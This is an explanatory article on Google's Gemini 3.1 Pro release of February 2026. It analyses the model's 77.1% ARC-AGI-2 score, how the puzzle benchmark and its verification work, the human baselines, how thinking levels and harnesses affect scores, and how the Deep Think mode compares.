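# Gemini 3.1 Pro: its February 2026 release, its 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, and what the tests showed

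## What Google released in February 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large language model from Google that reads text, pictures, sound and video and replies in text. Google released it on 19 February 2026, three months after its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and at the same price. The release was a preview, so customers could use the model before Google declared it generally available. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, now promotes Gemini 4 Argon in its place.

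Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, focuses on one result: the model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI models. Its tasks are visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified both scores. Google described the model as a "smarter, more capable baseline for complex problem-solving" and the puzzle result as "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro".

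That second phrase is broader than the score supports. In the table of launch results in the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the two models have much closer scores on most of the other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 91.9% to 94.3%. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images, it fell from 81.0% to 80.5%. These results do not contradict the puzzle score, since a score of 91.9% cannot double, but they make it hard to read "reasoning performance" as anything broader than performance on ARC-AGI-2.

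Google also said it was starting with a preview so that it could check the updates in use and make more progress on "ambitious agentic workflows" before general release. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal (a text window for typing commands). The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* reported a common complaint that Google's models used tools less efficiently than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google seems to have identified a weakness its customers already knew about.

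Li noted in *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’* that Google had never released a ".1" model before, and that the mid-cycle updates in the two previous generations were numbered ".5". Google had also released smaller improvements as dated previews under the same version number, as it did several times with Gemini 2.5. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* inferred from the number that Google considered the gains too large for another dated preview and too small for a new generation. That is a reasonable guess, but the announcement doesn't explain the number.

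### What kind of system it is

Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and their makers bill by the token. Gemini 3.1 Pro can take in up to 1 million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, a limit known as its context window. A single reply can run to 64,000 tokens, or about 48,000 words. Images and video also count toward the context window. Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* lists about 1,120 tokens for an image at the default resolution and about 70 for a frame of video.

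The model outputs only text, so it created all the visuals in Google's launch demonstrations by writing code. The examples included animated SVG files (which store pictures as written instructions), a dashboard tracking the International Space Station, and a simulated flock of starlings that the viewer steers with hand movements.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's architecture comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. The transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. A standard, dense transformer uses all of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and learns during training to route each token to only a few of them. Designers can therefore add parameters to increase the model's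 capacity without a matching rise in computation per token, which keeps down the cost of serving a very large model.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro first on web documents, code, images, audio and video, and then on examples of instructions and on human preferences between answers. The company also used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The data for this stage covered multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025.

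### What Google left out

Little is known about how Google developed Gemini 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. The 3.1 card's only sentence on this is that the new model "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". Google DeepMind refers readers to the older card for the architecture, training data, data processing, hardware and software. Neither card gives a parameter count. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models at length, called the newer card "thin" in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

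Google may have made Gemini 3.1 Pro by training Gemini 3 Pro further instead of starting again, though the available evidence does not prove it. Google DeepMind had stated that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of any earlier model, but it made no such statement about 3.1. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* also lists the same knowledge cutoff, January 2025, for both models. VentureBeat inferred that reinforcement learning had played a central part, because the gains were large on puzzles, coding and agent tasks, where a training program can check clearly whether an attempt succeeded. The inference is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

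The gap limits what anyone can conclude from the 77.1%. Better general reasoning would raise a puzzle score, but so would extensive training on similar puzzles, and Google's documents do not show how much each contributed.

### The rivals of the day

Google compared the model with four competitors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its table does not include a Chinese competitor released the same month.

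- Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model, released on 5 February 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* stresses its planning and its stamina on long coding jobs.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the cheaper sibling, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* presents as approaching Opus-level intelligence, and it was two days old when Google put it in the table.
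- GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's general model for professional work such as spreadsheets, presentations and long documents, announced on 11 December 2025 in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).
- GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's specialist in coding as an agent, which the company announced on 5 February in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).
- GLM-5, which Zeng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5*, presented as a model for software engineering by agents, came from the Chinese company Zhipu AI on 11 February under a licence that lets anyone download, change and reuse it.

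### Why one model can have several scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model, which means Google trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps take tokens and time. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and the model reasoned for 323.9 seconds before it produced the picture (Willison, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026).

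Customers can limit this with a setting that Google calls the thinking level and other companies call reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro has three levels, low, medium and high, and uses high by default. Google treats the levels as relative allowances and doesn't tie them to fixed numbers of tokens. The model answers faster and costs less at low, but at high it can work through problems that need several steps and usually scores better on hard benchmarks.

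Gemini 3 Pro had only low and high levels. According to VentureBeat, the new medium is similar to the old high, while the new high behaves like a small version of Deep Think, Google's mode that uses much more computation on each question. Google's table compares both models at "high", so if VentureBeat is right, the newer one was probably doing more reasoning per puzzle, and some unknown part of the 46-point rise may come from that. More computation does seem to help on this test, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a score of 84.6% for the full Deep Think mode.

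Comparisons between companies have the same difficulty. Anthropic offers four effort levels for Opus 4.6, the highest being "max", and OpenAI added a fifth level of its own, "xhigh", with GPT-5.2. Google's table shows each competitor at its top setting, which is about as fair as such a table can be, but the companies' settings have no common unit, so Anthropic's "max" is not necessarily equivalent to Google's "high".

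For agents, the harness can matter as much as the thinking level. A harness is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory during a test or a job. It determines, for instance, what the model sees after a command fails. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a terminal, gives a clear case, because Google's table has results from more than one harness:

| Model | Terminus-2 harness | Codex, OpenAI's own harness |
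|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | no result |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.2% |

In the shared harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.3-Codex by almost four points. With the harness OpenAI built for its own models, GPT-5.3-Codex finishes nearly nine points above Gemini's score. Both results are valid, but the shared harness is a better comparison of the models themselves because everything else stays the same. Someone choosing a coding product will care more about the second column because they buy the model and harness together.

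Smaller details also affect scores. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes the differences to the test's set-up (the prompt, the harness and the scoring method) and to how the tester accesses the model, such as through which provider. Epoch found that harnesses have a huge effect on tests of agents. Scores on question-and-answer tests vary less, but The Decoder's account of Epoch's work reported that one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

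One setting that differed was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. EleutherAI's popular testing library sets it to 0. Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 for every Gemini 3 model and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse answers, particularly in mathematics and reasoning. A tester who used the library's setting could therefore understate Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability without noticing.

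The computer that runs a test can also affect the score. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources. Under the strictest limits, a brief spike in memory use can shut down the test environment and fail a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. The benchmark's official leaderboard uses a more lenient system. A gap of a point or two between agents tested by different organisations is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

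### Who produced the evidence

The ARC Prize Foundation measured the puzzle scores, while Google compiled the launch table and ran the safety tests in its model card. Independent evaluators, chiefly Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, tested the model on their own sets of benchmarks, and researchers tested its reasoning in controlled experiments. Users voted between anonymous answers, and some, like Willison, wrote first-hand reports.

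Google probably copied most of the GPT-5.2 figures in its launch table from OpenAI's December announcement instead of testing the model again, since twelve of them match to the decimal. The copied figures reflect OpenAI's test conditions. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 in a research environment whose output can differ slightly from that of the public product. For the telecom part of τ2-bench, a simulation of customer support, it also added a short, generally helpful instruction to the prompt to boost performance. GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% there and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.3%. Google did not specify in the model card whether it gave its own model similar help, which could determine which model ranks first because the gap is so small.

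## The ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test and the 77.1% score

ARC-AGI stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, or ARC Prize.

### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle, or task, consists of grids of coloured cells, ranging in size from a single cell to 30 by 30. Each cell has one of ten values, shown to people as colours and stored in the data files as the digits 0 to 9. The solver first studies a few demonstration pairs, usually two to five. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then receives a test input and has to build the missing output grid, including choosing its height and width.

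Under the rules in ARC Prize's public repository for the test, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, an answer counts only if every cell is right. People and models get two attempts at each test input. Random guessing is hopeless because there are 10^900 ways to fill a 30-by-30 grid, but the second attempt helps when the examples fit more than one rule.

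Chollet, Knoop and colleagues' technical report on the test, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), illustrates the format with a public task labelled e3721c99. The input contains coloured rectangles with holes in them and, elsewhere, various shapes that also have holes. In the output, each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. A solver might first guess that a shape's size or position determines its colour, then rule that out by checking the next example pair.

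Suppose the key in the test input has a green rectangle with one hole and a red one with two. The solver counts the holes in each shape, colours the one-hole shapes green and the two-hole shapes red, and submits the whole grid. A miscount on one shape makes the entire answer wrong.

The puzzles require no schooling beyond counting. Their designers try to limit them to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes basic ideas of object persistence, small numbers, symmetry and connection. Children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world, unlike the science exams in Google's launch table.

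### What the second version added

ARC-AGI-1 had the same format, but by 2024 its weaknesses were clear. Entrants in a 2020 competition had together solved 49% of its private tasks, mostly by brute force, using programs that tried enormous numbers of simple grid operations until some combination fitted the demonstrations. Four competitions had also used the same 100 private tasks. Chollet and colleagues estimated that the organisers had disclosed 10,000 scores on them, each giving a small clue to the hidden tasks. The tasks were also easy for capable people. The two who originally tested the private set scored 97% and 98%, so the test could not distinguish between strong solvers.

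For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed the tasks that brute force had solved and wrote new ones with larger grids, more objects and more ideas per task. In the hole-counting puzzle, the solver faces one new difficulty: working out what symbols mean from the task itself. Other tasks combine several interacting rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole with the matching shape.

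In some tasks, the solver must apply a rule in sequence, placing objects one at a time. Each object's position depends on where the last one went, so the solver can't skip to the final state. In other tasks, the rule changes with the context. In one, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline.

These changes made the test much harder for the models of the time. In May 2025 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%, shared by two OpenAI models. One of them, o3 at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues generally treated scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. Nine months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

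### Why each score comes with a cost

Chollet built the tests around the idea that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, skill at any one task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. A chess program may beat every human player but be unable to learn draughts. The tests are meant to remove that advantage by using puzzles that nobody can have practised.

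ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-2* that brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles with unlimited resources, but that this would not be true intelligence. It has therefore reported a measure of efficiency with every score since the launch of ARC-AGI-2. It chose cost because that measure applies to both people and machines.

Cost per task captures only part of Chollet's idea, though. It measures what a finished model spends on a puzzle, at the retail price of its tokens. It excludes the company's spending on training and the number of similar puzzles the model was trained on, so a model can be cheap to run on these tasks even if it learned very inefficiently.

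### Public tasks, hidden tasks and verified scores

ARC Prize publishes 1,000 tasks for training models and 120 for evaluating them. It also has two unpublished sets of 120 tasks each, one private and one semi-private. ARC Prize uses the private set to score its competition, in which entrants' programs run without internet access. Commercial models such as Gemini run on their makers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send them the questions. It uses the semi-private set for this, which is called semi-private because outside companies' systems have handled the tasks.

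Hidden tasks matter because a developer can tune a system to public ones, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize created a semi-private set for ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, it retested some older systems. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9% to 5%. Tuning may not explain the whole drop, since the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were also easier.

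To make the three evaluation sets comparable, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 tested candidate tasks on people, then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. A model that does much better on the public set than on the semi-private set has therefore probably adapted to the public tasks.

A verified score is one that ARC Prize measured itself on unpublished tasks. The foundation's testing policy, as it stood in November 2026, sets out the procedure:

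- The model receives a task and returns an answer grid. It has no harness, and by default it cannot run code or search the web.
- The provider must agree not to retain any of the data.
- The score comes from a single run, costing at most $10,000, and ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs.
- ARC Prize calculates the cost from the provider's public prices.

At $0.96 per task, the whole test of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $115.

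The procedure is the same for every company, so the scores are more comparable than most of the figures in Google's launch table. However, verification does not prove that a model was never trained on anything like the test. ARC Prize acknowledges that tasks may leak to a limited extent over time, and the protection depends partly on providers keeping their word. A verified model may also have been trained heavily on similar public puzzles, a possibility that later experiments examined.

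ARC Prize's donors include AI companies. Under the foundation's policy, sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and no say over what the foundation tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models. A panel of three outside academics reviews the methods but does not check every result.

### The launch scores

At launch, ARC Prize posted rounded scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro of 77% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98% on ARC-AGI-1. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reproduced the post. The table below compares Gemini 3.1 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 result with those of its main rivals. The Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus costs come from *Gemini Takes the Lead*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the GPT-5.2 costs from its earlier article *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. The last column shows the cost per task divided by the score.

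| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 69.2% | $3.47 | $5.01 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 58% and 60%, depending on the setting.

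The costs also suggest that most of Gemini's gain came from changes to the model itself rather than from longer reasoning at the "high" setting. The two Gemini models have the same price per token, so the cost per task is a fair guide to how many tokens each one used. The newer model cost 19% more per task. That much extra reasoning is unlikely to explain a rise from 31.1% to 77.1%, especially since GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher.

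ARC-AGI-1 shows the same pattern. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52. The older test is now close to saturation, where the best models score too high for a benchmark to separate them.

Sources differ slightly on the scores of Anthropic's models. Google's table gives Opus 4.6 a score of 68.8%, not 69.2%. The difference seems to come from the effort setting, since Google listed the model at "max" and the higher score belongs to "high", one level below. Both figures probably come from ARC Prize, because Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026), published the same month, names the foundation's website as the source of its ARC-AGI-2 results. For Sonnet 4.6, Google's figure at "max" is 58.3%, while AI Stats, a site that collects scores from elsewhere, lists 60.4% in *ARC AGI 2*.

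Opus scored 0.4 points lower with more effort, which is about half a task on a 120-task test. A single run at each setting could easily differ by that much through luck. Half-tasks seem possible because some tasks have two test inputs and the leaderboard gives partial credit. Gemini's 77.1%, for example, works out at 92.5 tasks. Unfinished answers are another possible cause of the lower Opus score. ARC Prize sees more timeouts at higher reasoning levels, and according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it marks tasks without a complete output as incorrect.

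### How much of the lead could be chance

With only 120 tasks, luck affects every score on the test. A different set of 120 puzzles from the same designers would have suited each model a little better or a little worse. The usual way to estimate this is to treat the tasks as a random sample from all the puzzles the designers might have written. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is then the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For Gemini 3.1 Pro:

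√(0.771 × 0.229 / 120) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors, or 7.5 points either way, so the score is consistent with a true ability on such puzzles of about 70% to 85%. This margin covers both the choice of puzzles and the luck of a single run. It would be smaller for performance on these 120 tasks alone, because the choice of puzzles would no longer matter.

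The simplest way to compare two models is to combine their standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares, and taking the square root. Gemini 3 Pro's standard error is 4.2 points, which makes the standard error of the difference between the two Gemini models 5.7 points. The 46-point gain is eight times that, so chance can't account for it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35 to 57 points.

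The lead over Opus 4.6 is less certain. It is 7.9 points, or 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 19 points. If the two models were equally good at puzzles like these, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in six.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of puzzles, when in fact both models attempted the same 120. A paired comparison would be sharper. It ignores the tasks that both models solved or both failed, and looks only at those that one solved and the other did not. A lead of about ten tasks could arise in very different ways:

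- Gemini alone solved 15 tasks and Opus alone solved 5. Two equally able models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time, which would be fairly good evidence of a real lead.
- Gemini alone solved 30 and Opus alone solved 20. Equally able models would do this about 20% of the time, so the evidence would be weak.

We can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone. The same puzzles tend to be hard for different models, so the evidence for a lead is probably somewhat stronger than the simple calculation suggests. Gemini's cost advantage is much clearer, since Opus cost 3.6 times as much per task.

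### What people score

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the average person who took part in ARC Prize's tests, according to the foundation's data. ARC Prize's leaderboard nonetheless lists a human score of 100%, about 23 points above the model's 77.1%.

The data come from three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025, most of them in San Diego. Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people from varied professions and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. For tasks with more than one test input, solving one was enough. The 100% therefore means that every puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two of the people who tried it. ARC Prize labels this group score "Human Panel".

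Reported averages for human performance vary. Participants solved 62% of the test inputs they attempted across all candidate tasks, including those the designers later rejected. On the tasks the designers kept, they solved 66% of the inputs. The average is 75% when calculated task by task, but that figure seems to include the easier training tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* used 60% for the average test-taker.

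*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post critical of the leaderboard, argues for a lower human average. Its author read from a chart in the technical report that an average of 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize had said that nine or ten people attempted each task, so the author concluded that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks.

That estimate is probably too low, because the divisor of "nine or ten" looks too high. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test inputs, or 7.3 attempts per input. Dividing the attempts by the 1,417 tasks reported in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives 9.5, so the "nine or ten" may well count a person twice for attempting two inputs in the same task. If the semi-private inputs had a typical number of testers, 4.8 solvers out of 7.3 testers is 66%. This agrees with the average ARC Prize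 gives for the public evaluation tasks, which it matched to the semi-private ones for difficulty.

These people might well have scored higher than 66% under different conditions. The researchers counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on added a failure. According to the forum post, the payments encouraged this, because participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so it made sense to skip anything slow. However, the designers also removed the tasks that people had found hardest, which raised the average.

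The post also suggested that some puzzles might have several equally good answers, in which case even a perfect solver would often miss the intended one. Its author predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, which suggests that few puzzles are ambiguous, unless the hidden answers had leaked by then. Most puzzles that people missed were probably just difficult.

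The right human figure depends on the claim. The 100% supports the claim that the puzzles are fair, in that ordinary people without special training can solve every one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did beat the average participant, who scored about 66%, and even the bottom of the model's margin of error, just under 70%, is above that. No good figure exists for comparing it with a skilled human solver, because participants varied considerably in speed and accuracy, and no individual is known to have attempted all 120 semi-private tasks.

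## Deep Think: the same model with more computation

A week before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on the same hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, at about 14 times the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly produced both scores, so the difference roughly measures how much extra computation improves an already strong model.

### The upgrade of 12 February 2026

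Google first offered Deep Think to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in August 2025, running on Gemini 2.5. A version for Gemini 3 Pro followed on 4 December. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) gave this version's ARC-AGI-2 score as 45.1%, with the model allowed to run code. Google announced the next version on 12 February 2026 (*Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications*, 9to5Google, 2026).

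Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* presented the upgrade as a tool for research in science and engineering, where data are often messy and a problem may have no single correct answer. AI Ultra subscribers got access immediately. Selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply to use it through the API, which lets other software call the model. In one of Google's examples, Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, used Deep Think to review a technical paper, and it found a logical flaw that human peer reviewers had missed. Google chose the examples itself, so they don't show how often the mode succeeds. Google was also criticized for publishing no safety report with the upgrade.

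### Which model it runs on

The February announcement used the name "Gemini 3 Deep Think" and did not identify the underlying model. Zvi Mowshowitz at first took it for Gemini 3 Pro with better software around it, as he recalled in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Three pieces of evidence point to Gemini 3.1 Pro instead:

- When Google released 3.1 Pro a week later, it described the model as "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results.
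- Google DeepMind now calls the mode "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think" and describes it as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro". The scores it lists are the ones Google announced on 12 February.
- In the model card for 3.1 Pro, Google reported most of its tests for severe risks with the model in "Deep Think mode", and tested its hacking skills with and without that mode.

That establishes the base model, but not whether Deep Think uses exactly the same parameters. Google DeepMind defined the mode in the Gemini 3 Pro model card as an optional setting that improves problem-solving "at time of inference", meaning while the model is answering. Mowshowitz likewise called the February version a "runtime configuration" of 3.1 Pro. On this reading, Deep Think differs from standard 3.1 Pro only in the amount and organisation of the computation.

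Earlier versions of Deep Think involved more than extra computation. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think additional reinforcement learning and access to a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes the same additions for an advanced Deep Think that Google uses internally. Google may have done something similar for the February version, since "built on top of" could describe a model with or without additional training. If so, some of the gain over ordinary 3.1 Pro comes from training.

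### How more computation can help

*Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), Google's fullest public description of the method, describes how the model generates many ideas at once, considers them side by side, and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google calls this parallel thinking. The model also gets more time to think. Google has not disclosed how many lines of reasoning the February 2026 version follows, how it chooses between them, or how many tokens it uses, so the explanation below covers the general technique.

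Most simply, longer reasoning gives the model a chance to find a mistake and start again. In the hole-counting puzzle, a model with enough tokens can test and discard a wrong first guess before it answers.

Parallel attempts help in another way. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on any one attempt. If eight attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^8 ≈ 0.94, or 94%

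Real gains are smaller, partly because attempts by the same model are not independent. A model that misreads a puzzle once will often misread it the same way again. The model also has to identify which attempt is right. This is unusually easy with ARC puzzles, since the model can test any candidate rule on the demonstration pairs. Exam questions usually offer no such check, so the model has to evaluate its own arguments or use the answer that most of its attempts agree on.

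*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) plots Deep Think's scores against the computation it used. On a set of olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts, scores rose steadily to about 90% along a logarithmic scale of computation, so each further gain required much more computation than the last. The January 2026 version also consistently outscored the July 2025 version at the same amount of computation. On doctoral-level exercises, the score reached 30% early, fluctuated, and ended at about 38%.

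How a system uses its computation also matters. Google DeepMind built a mathematics agent called Aletheia around Deep Think, with a separate step that checks each candidate proof. Aletheia sends proofs with small errors to a reviser and starts over when a proof is badly flawed. It scored about 46% on the doctoral-level exercises, and Luong and Mirrokni reported that it reached higher quality with less computation.

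### What the extra computation bought

The table compares Deep Think with ordinary 3.1 Pro at its high thinking level. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests. The cost figure for a Deep Think task comes from Imbue (2026), an AI company that has worked on the same puzzles.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | Deep Think, February 2026 |
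|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | $0.96 | $13.62 |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task solved | $1.25 | $16.10 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | 96% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and code | 51.4% | 53.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Codeforces (Elo rating) | no published result | 3455 |

Deep Think solved about nine more of the 120 tasks than ordinary 3.1 Pro, and the whole test cost about $1,520 more. That is roughly $169 for each additional puzzle, compared with an average of about $16 for every puzzle Deep Think solved. Paying that much more might make sense for someone who needs one particular answer, but it is very poor value for solving puzzles in bulk.

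Even Deep Think's nine-puzzle lead over 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. The lead is about 1.5 standard errors, by the same simple calculation that gave 1.4 for Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The two-point deficit on ARC-AGI-1 is only a couple of puzzles on a nearly saturated test, so it is even easier to attribute to chance.

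ARC Prize notes on its leaderboard that some costs are provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. Deep Think's cost is probably one of these, because Google had given only selected customers API access to it. If so, the two settings have the same assumed price per token, and Deep Think used about 14 times as many tokens.

Outside the puzzles, the gains were small where a direct comparison exists. Deep Think added four points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, two points with tools, and one point on MMMU-Pro. Google computed Deep Think's exam scores itself, whereas ARC Prize verified the puzzle scores. In the hacking tests, Google found no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable, even at high levels of computation. When Google took cost into account, the results with Deep Think were considerably worse.

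Codeforces looks like the exception. The February Deep Think was rated 943 Elo points above Gemini 3 Pro's 2512, a gap that implies the higher-rated contestant would win more than 99 times in 100. But Google published no Codeforces rating for ordinary 3.1 Pro, so an unknown part of that gap comes from the new model rather than the extra computation. On ARC-AGI-2, which does have a score for ordinary 3.1 Pro, that model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the February Deep Think.

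3.1 Pro has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score in Google's launch table only because the table has no column for Deep Think. On release day, 3.1 Pro had the best ARC-AGI-2 score at about a dollar per task. Imbue also correctly described it that month as the strongest model on the leaderboard with a publicly available API.

### Two earlier cases

Deep Think can use far more computation than a task needs. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task, 4cd1b7b2, with 96 reasoning tokens, or about 70 words, while the earlier Deep Think used 138,000, enough to fill a novel. Such waste helps explain why the December version was so expensive. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) put its cost at $77.16 per ARC-AGI-2 task for a score of 45%, or about $171 per puzzle solved.

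The startup Poetiq got more out of Gemini 3 Pro than Deep Think did, for less money. It built a harness of a type ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. Such a loop typically asks the model for many candidate solutions, checks them against the demonstration pairs, uses the failures to guide the next round, and repeats until a candidate fits every pair. ARC Prize verified that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31. The model was the same in both tests, so the 23-point gain came from the harness and the additional calls it made.

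Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. The Decoder later reported that the harness reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, but this was on the public tasks, so the score is not comparable with the verified ones. The harness was also specific to ARC puzzles. Getting the same benefit in legal work, for example, would require an equally reliable way to check answers.

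Gemini 3.1 Pro then beat Poetiq's verified 54% by 23 points without a harness, at about a thirtieth of the cost per task. The cost per solved puzzle fell from about $57 to $1.25. ARC Prize (2025) had predicted in December that improvements of this kind would eventually move "behind the API", into the commercial systems. Google may have trained 3.1 Pro to do internally some of what Poetiq's software did from outside, but it has not said so. Whatever the method, the cost per task is too low for 3.1 Pro to have reasoned at anything like the length the harness required.

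### How quickly ordinary models catch up

The same thing has happened with Deep Think itself. Here each score without the mode stands beside the score with it:

| Base model | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools: ordinary / Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2: ordinary / Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% / 34.8% | no comparable pair |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% / 41.0% | 31.1% / 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% / 48.4% | 77.1% / 84.6% |

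In every case the next ordinary model scored higher than the previous Deep Think. Three generations are a small sample, and the 45.1% was scored with the use of code, but on these two tests the Deep Think that customers paid for in December scored lower than the ordinary model released in February.

The ARC-AGI-2 gain in the last row is smaller because ordinary 3.1 Pro failed fewer puzzles, not because Deep Think had become less useful there. Deep Think eliminated about a third of those failures, compared with about a fifth of Gemini 3 Pro's.

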